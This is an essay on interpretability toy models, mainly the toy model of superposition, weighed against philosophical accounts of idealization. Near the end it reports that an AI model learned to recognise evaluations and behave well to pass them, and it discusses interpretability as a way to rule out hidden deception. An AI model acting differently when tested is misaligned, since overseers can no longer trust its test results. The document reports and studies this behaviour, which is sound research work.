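# Toy Models in Interpretability: Steps Toward Realistic Networks, or Several Partial Models Kept Side by Side?

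## The toy model of superposition and what it leaves out

In research on artificial neural networks, a toy model is a very small network trained on artificial data of known structure. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks store and use information, build toy models because the networks they want to understand, large language models, are huge and there are no known answers to check their findings against. A widely used example is the toy model of superposition, which a team from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard University published in 2022. It can be written in two equations, and it is an inaccurate picture of a trained language model in ways its builders knew about.

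Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealization, and they disagree about what idealizations are for. Some distortions seem temporary, to be removed one by one as the science improves. Others may always be needed to keep a model simple enough to understand, in which case a field ends up with several partial models that contradict one another. Whether the distortions in the toy model of superposition are temporary or permanent depends largely on what the model leaves out.

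### Networks, neurons and features

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) defines a neural network as a cascade of linear and nonlinear maps on vectors (lists of numbers). The linear maps multiply the numbers by weights, add them up and shift the result by a constant, the bias. The usual nonlinear map in this research, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to lower a loss, a numerical measure of error. The numbers that appear inside the network on a given input are its activations. A neuron is one slot in a list to which the network applies a nonlinear function slot by slot. The number of slots is the layer's dimension, or width. Nearly all large language models are transformers. These networks have many layers, which alternate between attention, which moves information between the words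 of a text, and ordinary neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. If each direction lay along a single neuron, one could read the network neuron by neuron. Image classifiers do contain some neurons that each match a single feature, such as a curve. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced the toy model. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

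Superposition is a proposed explanation of how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions can contain only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore represent more than m features if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, readings along overlapping directions are somewhat wrong. If features are sparse, so that each is absent from most inputs, interference is rare enough that the benefit of representing more features outweighs the errors.

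The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover all of the features to within a stated tolerance. This is useful because polysemantic neurons have other causes too. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions do not overlap. Networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own can also develop polysemantic neurons by chance, because of their random starting weights.

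A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It converts the first network's activations into a much longer list of coefficients, most of which a penalty pushes to zero, and then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the few directions whose coefficients are not zero. Each direction is a candidate feature. In a comment published alongside Elhage and colleagues' paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture reported that a sparse autoencoder run on artificial data found directions almost identical to the ones they had built into the data. Their first results on activations from a small language model were inconclusive. The method has since advanced considerably, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces its use on transformers back to this exploration of superposition.

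### The 2022 model

The toy network's task is to squeeze a long vector into a short one and get it back. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Elhage and colleagues picture it as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has a neuron to itself. Each entry xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The network then computes

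h = Wx

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The short vector h is the compressed version of the input, and column Wᵢ of the table is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, and b is a list of n biases. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, sets how much a mistake about that feature costs.

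The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Let W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so the two features point in opposite directions along the same line. The compressed vector h then has a single entry, x₁ − x₂.

| Input x | h | Before the ReLU | Output x' | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
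| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) | 0.5 |

When only one of the two features is active, its interference on the other is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the network recovers both values exactly. When both are active, they partly cancel, and the network gives the same output for (0.8, 0.5) as for (0.3, 0).

How much this matters depends on S. At S = 0.95, neither feature is active in 90.25% of cases, exactly one in 9.5%, and both in 0.25%, so the shared arrangement goes wrong on one input in 400. The alternative, W = [1, 0], stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second, so it goes wrong whenever the second is active, which is one input in 20. Under the uniform distribution, dropping a feature gives an average loss of 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. With sharing, each output is off by the smaller of the two values when both features are active. The average square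 of that error is 1/6, so the average loss is 0.0025 × 2 × 1/6, or about 0.0008, a twentieth of the loss from dropping a feature.

For dense features the comparison can reverse. The bias lets the network output a dropped feature's average value instead of zero, and the shared arrangement above does worse than this improved version of W = [1, 0] once each feature is active more than 4/7 of the time. Shi and colleagues work through a near-identical example in which features are either on or off and a dropped feature is read as zero; there the crossover comes at one half. Their example also isolates the ReLU's effect, because the best purely linear readout of the same one-dimensional code accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

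The same reasoning covers larger cases. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap between two directions, whatever its sign. Elhage and colleagues point out that overlap never helps under this loss, because a linear network can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the others. With the ReLU restored, and for inputs with a single feature active at full strength, the second term becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive overlaps as well. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but these hardly contribute to the total loss as S approaches 1.

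### What training produced

None of this guarantees that training will find the shared arrangement, so experiments were needed to test it. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, training on dense data led to the linear solution, in which the two most important features get perpendicular directions and the other three are not represented. At 80% sparsity, the network stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line, as in the example above. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon.

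Elhage and colleagues then returned to two features in one dimension and varied both the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, training ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either not represented, shared the dimension or took it over, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. They call this a phase change, and directly calculating the loss for the three candidate solutions gave a similar map of outcomes. Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced core results from an early draft. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the two-feature case without biases exactly and found a regime that the original team had missed. When features are dense and both are important, the two have nearly the same weight and the network does not distinguish them.

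The most surprising results concern geometry. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the team measured what share of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. One might expect a smooth spread of values as sparsity changes. The scores clustered instead at particular fractions, which Elhage and colleagues matched to regular shapes: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 2/5 for pentagons, 3/8 for a figure called the square antiprism. Several of these also solve the Thomson problem, an old puzzle about how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. During training, features jumped abruptly from one fraction to another, and the loss dropped as they did so.

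Real networks compute with features as well as storing them, so the team also trained a variant to output the absolute value of each input, with inputs now between −1 and 1. Computing this exactly, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. The experiment used 40 neurons for 100 features. When features were dense, each neuron served just one feature. When each feature was active once in a thousand inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network still produced a useful approximation.

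In a network of this kind with slight superposition, the team could trace part of the mechanism. One neuron takes in two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and passes them on with weights 1/2 and 2, so the first feature interferes strongly with the second output, while the second feature barely affects the first output. Another neuron lowers the second output when that interference would be positive, and the final ReLU removes what is left. This is good evidence that computation in superposition is possible, but it comes from one function, absolute value, and Elhage and colleagues list whether that function is typical as an open question.

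"Toy Models of Superposition" also links superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. When features overlap, an attacker can disturb an important feature through unimportant ones. As superposition formed, the model's vulnerability to such alterations more than tripled.

### The simplifying assumptions

The toy model makes three assumptions about the data that are meant to hold for real networks: features are sparse, they outnumber the neurons, and some matter more than others. The basic model distorts real networks in other ways, which are listed below.

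1. The features are known in advance. The researcher writes them into x and can check afterwards which ones the network kept. For a trained language model nobody has the list, and the definition of a feature is itself unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three and lean, without much attachment, towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron".
2. The features are independent, so that the presence of one gives no information about any other. In real text and images, features come in bundles: fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together.
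3. The features are equally sparse. The definition allows a separate Sᵢ for each feature, but most of the experiments use one S for all.
4. Each feature is one-dimensional, a single number along a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models of concepts that span several dimensions and of quantities that vary along curves.
5. The task is copying. The ideal output is the input, whereas a language model has to predict the next piece of text and must compute new features from old ones to do so.
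6. One weight matrix both stores and reads. Because the readout is Wᵀ, there is no doubt about which direction belongs to a feature, and this is one of the reasons the team gives for the choice. It has a price. For a purely linear readout of uncorrelated, non-sparse features whose directions are evenly spread, Shi and colleagues show that the shared matrix produces n/m times the error of the best separate one, which is 2.5 times for five features in two dimensions.
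7. There is no depth and no attention. The network compresses once and reads out once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates the toy model in a general theory of deep learning, names normalization and attention routing among the things that real networks contain.

The 2022 paper already relaxes some of these assumptions. It tests correlated and unequally sparse features, and it drops assumptions 5 and 6 in the absolute-value network. Later researchers have relaxed more, but the basic version remains in use. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses it with equal importance for every feature. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) again uses toy models, this time to study apparent connections that exist between features only because the features share dimensions.

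### What the team expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues describe their toy models as "useful proxies" for the superposition they suspect in real networks, and they ask how to tell whether the proxies are good. Their best check is whether the models agree with what researchers had already seen. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature, and so does the absolute-value network. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the polysemantic share grows in later layers, which would make sense if later layers detect rarer things, since the toy model links rarity to superposition. Neurons in the first neuron layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic, and the features one would expect there, such as the word "die" in German as opposed to English, are very sparse. This agreement is fairly weak support,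 because the toy model was built to explain polysemantic neurons in the first place.

The team's intuition was that superposition would probably generalize to real networks, along with the division into clean and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They were much less sure about the geometry and the abrupt jumps during training. They wrote that the geometry seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to the toy model.

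## Weisberg's three kinds of idealization and how to tell them apart

Whether researchers should fix the toy model's oddly regular geometry depends on what they want the model for. Philosophers of science have classified idealizations by purpose, and Michael Weisberg's classification is influential. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) observes that thirty years of writing about idealization had produced little agreement about its nature or justification. He argues that scientists who distort their models are doing one of three things. His examples come from the natural sciences, and no published work seems to apply his taxonomy to toy models of neural networks, so applying it to them goes beyond what he wrote.

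### Four questions and three examples

The three kinds differ in how a scientist would answer four questions.

| | Galilean | Minimalist | Multiple-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why distort? | To make the problem tractable | To isolate the causes that make a difference | Because the modelers' aims conflict |
| Should the distortion fade as science advances? | Yes | No | No |
| One model or several? | One, improved over time | One | Several, incompatible with one another |
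| Which ideal guides the work? | Completeness | Only the main causes | No fixed one; it varies with the aim |

Galilean idealization is named after Galileo's work on falling bodies. He wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance, but he had no vacuum. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) describes how he used the least resistant medium available and assumed that bodies fell in it approximately as they would in a vacuum. Later scientists could produce a near-vacuum and no longer needed the assumption.

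Weisberg's modern example is computational chemistry. A molecule's properties follow from its wavefunction, which obeys the Schrödinger equation, but nobody can solve that equation exactly for a molecule with many interacting electrons. Chemists started with drastic simplifications. In the Hartree–Fock method, each electron responds only to the averaged charge of the others, which for a helium atom gives an energy about 1.5% off. Later methods put back the way electrons avoid one another, but they need far more computation. With one widely used method, doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the work by roughly 128. As computers improved, chemists used the extra power to calculate more accurate wavefunctions.

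The Ising model, an example of minimalist idealization, represents a magnet as a row or grid of points, each either up or down. Neighboring points have lower energy when they match, and heat disrupts this matching. On a two-dimensional grid, this is enough to produce a sharp transition. Most points agree below a critical temperature, which makes the grid magnetic, and the agreement disappears above it. The model leaves out almost everything about iron or nickel atoms. A physicist who wants to know why magnetism vanishes at a critical temperature has no reason to add those details, because the transition does not depend on them.

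The philosopher Michael Strevens, on whom Weisberg draws, gives a similar account of Boyle's law. One explanation of the law assumes that gas molecules never collide. Molecules do collide, but at low pressure the collisions do not change the prediction, and by leaving them out the explainer tells the reader that they are irrelevant.

Weisberg's example of multiple-models idealization is the US National Weather Service, which at the time ran three models of the atmosphere with different and incompatible simplifying assumptions. It had found that using all three gave more accurate forecasts than relying on any one of them. The general reason for using several models, which Weisberg takes from the biologist Richard Levins, is that aims such as generality and precision trade off against each other.

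In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) kept the same three kinds and again gave each its own justification. The second question in the table is important for telling them apart. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) note that philosophers distinguish kinds of idealization largely by whether de-idealization is desirable. They also doubt that scientists can simply reverse their simplifications.

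### Bohr's atom, step by step

Weisberg's account of the Galilean kind comes from McMullin (1985), in *Galilean Idealization*, who also discusses experiments that simplify the physical situation itself. McMullin's main example of simplifying a model is the atom that Niels Bohr proposed in 1913. An electron orbits a nucleus of charge Z, only certain orbits are possible, and the n-th has energy

Eₙ = −hcRZ²/n²

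where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and R is the Rydberg constant, which the model predicts from the mass and charge of the electron. An electron that drops from orbit m to orbit n emits light whose wavenumber (the number of waves per unit length) is RZ²(1/n² − 1/m²). Bohr knew that he was simplifying. His nucleus stayed at rest, as if it were infinitely heavy, and his electron obeyed Newton's mechanics, although in the lowest orbit of hydrogen it moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light.

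The resting nucleus was the first simplification to go. In 1912 the astrophysicist Alfred Fowler had produced spectral lines, apparently from hydrogen, that fitted the formula only if n could take half-integer values. Bohr suggested that they came from helium atoms that had lost one electron. For these Z is 2, and

4R(1/3² − 1/4²) = R(1/1.5² − 1/2²)

so whole numbers for helium look like half-integers for hydrogen. A small discrepancy remained. With a nucleus at rest, the constant for helium should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, and Fowler's measurements put it slightly higher. If the nucleus can move, R shrinks by about one part in 1,800 for hydrogen and one part in 7,300 for the heavier helium. The ratio becomes 4.0016, which removes most of the discrepancy.

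Relativity came next. Through a high-resolution spectroscope, each hydrogen line turns out to be two or more lines very close together, and Bohr's model could not explain this fine structure. In 1915 and 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits, a second quantum number k that runs from 1 to n, and relativistic mechanics. An orbit with k = n is a circle, and smaller values of k give longer ellipses. To a good approximation, the energy for hydrogen becomes

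E = −(hcR/n²) [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

where α is about 1/137, the electron's speed in the lowest orbit as a fraction of the speed of light. For n = 2, the correction inside the brackets is α²/16 for the circle and 5α²/16 for the ellipse. Bohr's single level therefore splits into two that differ by about 13 parts in a million. Setting α to zero, which amounts to treating the electron as infinitely slow compared with light, makes the two levels coincide and gives Bohr's formula back.

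*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) explains why this counts as a check on the original model. Sommerfeld's theory was more realistic and approximated Bohr's wherever the electron moved slowly, so Bohr's main results had not depended on ignoring relativity. The check was partial, since the proton still had no internal structure. McMullin went further and argued that a model can be corrected in this way only if it already roughly fits the real structure of the atom. He thought this was perhaps the best argument for believing that scientific theories are approximately true.

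Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, checked this account against the physicists' papers and letters and found that it fit them badly. Sommerfeld kept circular orbits in the theory alongside his ellipses and even treated circles as the most likely orbits. Bohr and Sommerfeld said they introduced ellipses to account for the observed spectrum, and neither mentioned removing a simplification. Physicists added the electron's spin in 1925 in response to another anomaly, and McMullin himself conceded that the original model had given no reason to expect it. Luo and Chua add that circular orbits were hardly an idealization. Bohr had allowed for ellipses in 1913 and remarked that the choice made no difference to the calculation for a single electron.

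Others read the history more favorably. *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, calls the ellipses, the second quantum number and the relativistic corrections well motivated. The relativistic correction does look like a textbook case, since physicists knew the Newtonian treatment was only approximate, and Schindler reports that Bohr raised the point in a 1914 letter. The harder problem for McMullin is that electrons do not travel in orbits. Sommerfeld got the right formula from what the historian Helge Kragh calls "an utterly inadequate model". If a model this wrong can be successfully corrected several times, successfully relaxing a toy model's assumptions is better evidence about where its results hold than about whether its underlying picture is true.

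### Ideals that nobody reaches

The representational ideals in the last row of the table are, in Weisberg's sense, rules about what to include in a model combined with rules about how accurately to represent it. He describes five. COMPLETENESS requires the model to include every property of the target and every outside influence on it, all represented as accurately as possible. SIMPLICITY requires including as little as possible, provided that the model still behaves roughly as the target does, which suits teaching and the first trial of an idea. 1-CAUSAL includes only the main causes of the phenomenon. MAXOUT calls for the most accurate and precise output, however the model produces it, so a black box is acceptable. P-GENERAL calls for a model that applies to as many possible targets as it can, including targets that do not exist.

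These ideals would give someone studying a large language model different goals. Under COMPLETENESS, she would have to account for every feature and every weight. If she wanted to explain why the model refuses a request, under 1-CAUSAL she could stop once she had found the handful of features that lead it to refuse. Under MAXOUT, she could predict the refusals with a second network that she understands no better than the first. P-GENERAL would favor a theory of superposition that covers any network with more features than dimensions, whether or not anyone has built it.

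COMPLETENESS is unattainable, and Luo and Chua object to it on that ground. Physicists do not have a full representation of anything. If an idealized model needed one to be justified, Bohr's model would have been unjustified in the 1920s, when nobody knew what was inside a proton. Luo and Chua prefer McMullin's more modest wording, in which scientists improve a model by "gradually adding back the complexities".

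The objection works against COMPLETENESS as a condition for trusting a model. Weisberg also uses COMPLETENESS to rank existing models and to direct research, and neither use requires anyone to reach it. For example, Bohr's model of the atom is more complete with a moving nucleus than with a fixed one, and adding relativity makes it more complete again. For directing research, whatever the best current model leaves out is the next thing to work on.

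COMPLETENESS alone cannot rank a model of the atom with a moving nucleus and no relativity against one with relativity and a fixed nucleus. Using a different ideal can also reverse the order of the models. By SIMPLICITY, Bohr's first version is best. By 1-CAUSAL, the best model depends on the phenomenon being explained, since relativity is unnecessary for explaining why hydrogen has separate spectral lines but essential for explaining why each line is double.

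### The same equation under two kinds

Weisberg's example of a model that falls under two kinds is the harmonic oscillator, which chemists use to describe the vibration of a chemical bond. It treats the bond as a spring. If r is the distance between two atoms and r₀ the distance at which they rest, the energy stored in the bond is

V = ½k(r − r₀)²

where k is now the stiffness of the spring. Quantum mechanics then gives evenly spaced energy levels, so light that lifts the molecule by two levels should have exactly twice the frequency of light that lifts it by one. Real bonds weaken as they stretch, and eventually break, so their levels crowd together. Hydrogen chloride absorbs light at a wavenumber of about 2,886 per centimeter for one level and about 5,668 for two, where the spring model predicts 5,772.

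One chemist may use the spring because it is easy to calculate with, and plan to switch to a more realistic energy curve as soon as she can. For her it is a Galilean idealization. Another may want to know why the vibration slows by more than a quarter when deuterium, which is twice as heavy, replaces the hydrogen. The spring model explains this almost completely, because its frequency is proportional to √(k/μ), where μ is a combined mass of the two atoms, and the swap changes μ but not k. He has found the factors that make the difference and has no reason to complicate the model, so for him the idealization is minimalist. The two chemists use the same equation but differ in their aims and in what they will do next.

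By the same reasoning, how we classify the toy model of superposition depends on how researchers use it, so inspecting its two equations is not enough. One research group may use the model as a first step toward a fuller account, while another uses it to isolate the effect of sparsity.

### A possible fourth kind

Rohwer and Rice think the taxonomy misses something, though they add that Weisberg never claimed it was exhaustive. Their main example is the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced into biology in 1973. Animals of the same species often settle contests by display and retreat, although one might expect natural selection to favor fierce fighters. Biologists commonly explained this restraint by its benefit to the group or species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether selection among individuals could produce it.

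In the game, Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, and Doves display but retreat from anyone who attacks. The prize is worth V and an injury costs C, with C greater than V. Two Hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average, a Hawk takes all of V from a Dove, and two Doves get V/2 each. If a share p of the population are Hawks, then a Hawk can expect

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

and a Dove can expect (1 − p)V/2. The two are equal when p = V/C. With a prize worth 2 and an injury costing 10, the population settles at 20% Hawks, and only 4% of contests are between two Hawks. Restraint is therefore possible without any appeal to the good of the group. The model assumes an infinite population, random pairing, asexual reproduction and several other things that hold for no real animals.

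Rohwer and Rice argue that Maynard Smith and Price's game fits none of Weisberg's three kinds of idealization. It is not multiple-models idealization, because a single model was enough for what Maynard Smith and Price wanted to show. It is not Galilean, because the model has no particular target that it could come to resemble, and more computing power would give no reason to remove the assumptions, which let the result cover a wide range of very different species. Nor is it minimalist, because it does not accurately represent the causes at work in any real population. They call this further kind hypothetical pattern idealization. Such a model can be explanatory, in that it gives people true beliefs that bear on a question, without explaining what happened in any actual case. They suggest that Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model works the same way. It shows that a mild preference for similar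 neighbors is enough to segregate a neighborhood, whatever the causes of segregation in a given city.

The step that excludes minimalist idealization is the most open to dispute. One could reply that the game represents a real cause, natural selection acting on individuals, very abstractly. Rohwer and Rice answer that no real population undergoes the type of selection the game describes. But the Ising model counts as minimalist even though no magnet is a grid of two-state points. The difference must lie in whether the modeler claims that the causes in the model are at work in the target, which again depends on the modeler's aims. P-GENERAL also covers part of what Rohwer and Rice describe, since models of merely possible systems have value under it. Their objection still has force, because none of Weisberg's three kinds easily fits a single, very general model that nobody intends to improve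 or to combine with others.

The toy model of superposition has at least one use like this. It shows how a network could come to have polysemantic neurons, and this would remain possible even if no language model arranged its features in a pentagon. But "Toy Models of Superposition" also offers the model as a proxy for real networks.

### What to look for in a research program

If the kind of idealization depends on researchers' aims and practice, we have to classify a whole research program by what its members write and do. Weisberg's questions suggest four things an outsider can observe, though he does not provide a list of tests.

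Researchers' stated aims are the easiest to find. Calling a model a first step toward a full account suggests Galilean idealization, and saying that no single model could serve every purpose suggests multiple-models idealization. Such statements are weak evidence on their own. They often come from introductions and closing discussions, where authors have reasons to sound ambitious, and researchers in the same field may have different aims. The record can also lack such statements, as Schindler found when he looked for talk of de-idealization in Bohr and Sommerfeld.

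How researchers respond to growth in computing power is a more revealing test of which kind of idealization they are using. Rohwer and Rice point out that a Galilean idealization loses its justification once progress overcomes the obstacle that made it necessary. Computational chemists accordingly made their models more realistic as computers improved. A minimalist would leave the model alone or run it on a larger grid, and a group with several models would use the new power on all of them. To apply this test to neural networks, one has to check what the obstacle was. An ordinary computer could handle a far more complicated version of the toy model, but researchers lack a list of the features in a real language model. Better methods for finding features would therefore provide a fairer test than faster chips. It also matters how researchers use extra computing power, because training the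 same toy network with ten times as many features makes it larger but no more realistic.

If researchers are improving a single model, we would also expect them to stop using the old versions in their research. Old models can remain useful for teaching, as Bohr's atom has because it is simple, long after physicists stopped using it to discover anything. But if specialists keep using an old model for new results after a more realistic one becomes available, that counts against the Galilean reading. It does not decide between the alternatives, since they might keep the model to isolate a cause, to demonstrate a possibility, or to serve an aim that the newer model serves badly.

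The best evidence for multiple-models idealization specifically is that the same people use several models together and expect to keep needing all of them. The weather service did this with the three models it ran for the same forecasts. Coexistence alone is much weaker evidence, because rival groups may each be waiting for their own model to replace the others. The models must also conflict. An account of how a network stores features and an account of how it moves information between words can both be true, so using both is ordinary division of labor. It would be multiple-models idealization if the same researchers used two incompatible models of what the features are, each for a different purpose, because neither model was adequate for both.

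## The case for toy models as first steps toward a full account

In a Galilean idealization, the modeler leaves something out now and intends to put it back later. For the toy model of superposition, the full account would list every feature in a real language model and what each one does. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list in 2022, mainly for safety. The toy model was a good place to start because they could solve it and, since they had chosen its features, check the answer.

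### Why a safety claim might need the whole network

Developers want to be sure that an AI system will never deliberately deceive people. Tests cannot establish this because they cover only some of the inputs the system might receive. Elhage and colleagues propose examining the network's parts as well as its behavior. With a complete list of features, a researcher could make claims that begin "no feature in this network" and might also discover dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

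The most obvious claim, that no feature represents deception, would probably be false of any capable model, because a model has to represent deception to make sense of a detective story. The team therefore suggests a subtler claim, that no features related to deception take part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation.

An incomplete list of features gives much weaker support for such claims. If researchers had found 99% of the features, the one that mattered could still be in the missing 1%, and measures of average error might not reveal that it was missing. In the toy model, dropping a feature that is active on one input in a million adds only about 0.0000003 to the average loss. Features this rare are realistic. Elhage and colleagues guess that several of their own names appear less than once in a million tokens (words or parts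 of words), yet language models contain information about them.

In the toy model, features that occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, so superposition may cause little trouble on a narrow range of inputs. The team does not consider this enough for safety, because a safety claim has to hold on every input, including ones unlike anything in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that advocates of full understanding still argue this way, saying that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures or internal deception.

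The list would be long, but perhaps not hopelessly so. Although the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension m, a network cannot use them all, because the number of features active at once grows with the total number n. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, imply that m must be at least some constant times

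n(1 − S) log(1/(1 − S))

Ignoring the constant, this allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time. For a given sparsity, the number of features grows only in proportion to the width of the layer. Elhage and colleagues call this good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, though the limit rises quickly as features get rarer.

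### Three routes to the list

The team calls any method that produces the full list of features a "solution to superposition". If feature directions didn't overlap, a researcher could find one, subtract it from the activations and look for the next, but because they do overlap, each subtraction also removes part of other features. If she already knew all the directions, though, compressed sensing would very probably let her convert the activations into those of a larger, imaginary network with a neuron for each feature.

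One route is to train networks that have no superposition. In the toy model this takes only an extra term in the loss, λΣⱼ|hⱼ|, which penalizes activity in the compressed vector and makes the network drop its less important features. The network then performs worse, and a language model, with its many rare features, might perform much worse. "Toy Models of Superposition" sees some promise in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each input. Neurons for German text need not run on French text, so such a model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation and has less need to share them among features.

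Another approach is to leave the trained network unchanged and use sparse autoencoders to look for the feature directions afterwards. The network performs exactly as well as before, but nobody knows in advance how many directions there are to find.

The third route combines the two. Training should settle on an amount of superposition where the slope of the loss is zero. Reducing superposition from there by a small amount δ raises the loss only in proportion to δ², so a little can be removed with almost no effect on performance. The superposition that remains should be easier to decode.

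Elhage and colleagues thought that all three routes could work on their toy models but looked very difficult for large language models. They took hope from the sharp boundaries in their experiments. If superposition vanishes on one side of a boundary, it may be possible to get rid of it altogether. A language model without superposition would be useful even if it performed badly, because researchers could read off its features and use them as an answer key when studying ordinary models. The plan runs from toy networks, through a weak but readable language model, to models that people use. This looks like Galilean idealization, although the team does not use Weisberg's terms.

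### Which groups still want a complete account

Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how networks compute their outputs, announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress toward full understanding, by the team and by others, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component of a network, the network partly compensates, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Models now also act over many turns and use outside tools, which complicates the algorithm researchers must explain.

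The Google DeepMind team prefers to work on problems where it can measure success on current models, and its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers computed a direction in its activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team points out that the researchers did this with a highly incomplete understanding of the model.

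This example shows that partial understanding can be very useful for safety, but it does not answer the argument from 2022. Anthropic's researchers needed only one clear case to show that misbehavior was present, while Elhage's team wanted to show that a kind of misbehavior was absent, which takes a complete search. The DeepMind team still calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sounds more pessimistic in an interview with Wiblin, who reports in his introduction that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tasks that connect to concrete safety goals.

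One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and that asking researchers for a path to impact may steer them away from important science. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the old aim more fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He still wants "to fully understand how neural networks work", and he compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it runs, a method that gives no warning of when the fix will fail.

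Gao also describes a sequence of steps, in which an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. He thinks methods that can never handle the largest models would still be worth developing for what they reveal about small ones. Few statements in the field come closer to the Galilean reading. He admits that full understanding "might not even be possible", and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

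The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, starts with even smaller networks. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and biases), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC argues that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions. Hilton (2026) reports in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* that it can still be remarkably hard to fully understand small networks trained on tasks like finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

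Hilton's eventual goal is to understand a frontier model completely, but he proposes a nearer target. Researchers would estimate a network's average loss by reasoning about its weights, at least as accurately as they could by running it on random inputs with the same computing budget. In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension at 95% sparsity, a short calculation gave the loss exactly. Sampling would take roughly 96,000 random inputs to estimate it with a typical error of 10%, because only one input in 400 produces any loss. Reasoning easily beats sampling in this tiny case, but the difficulty is keeping that advantage as networks grow.

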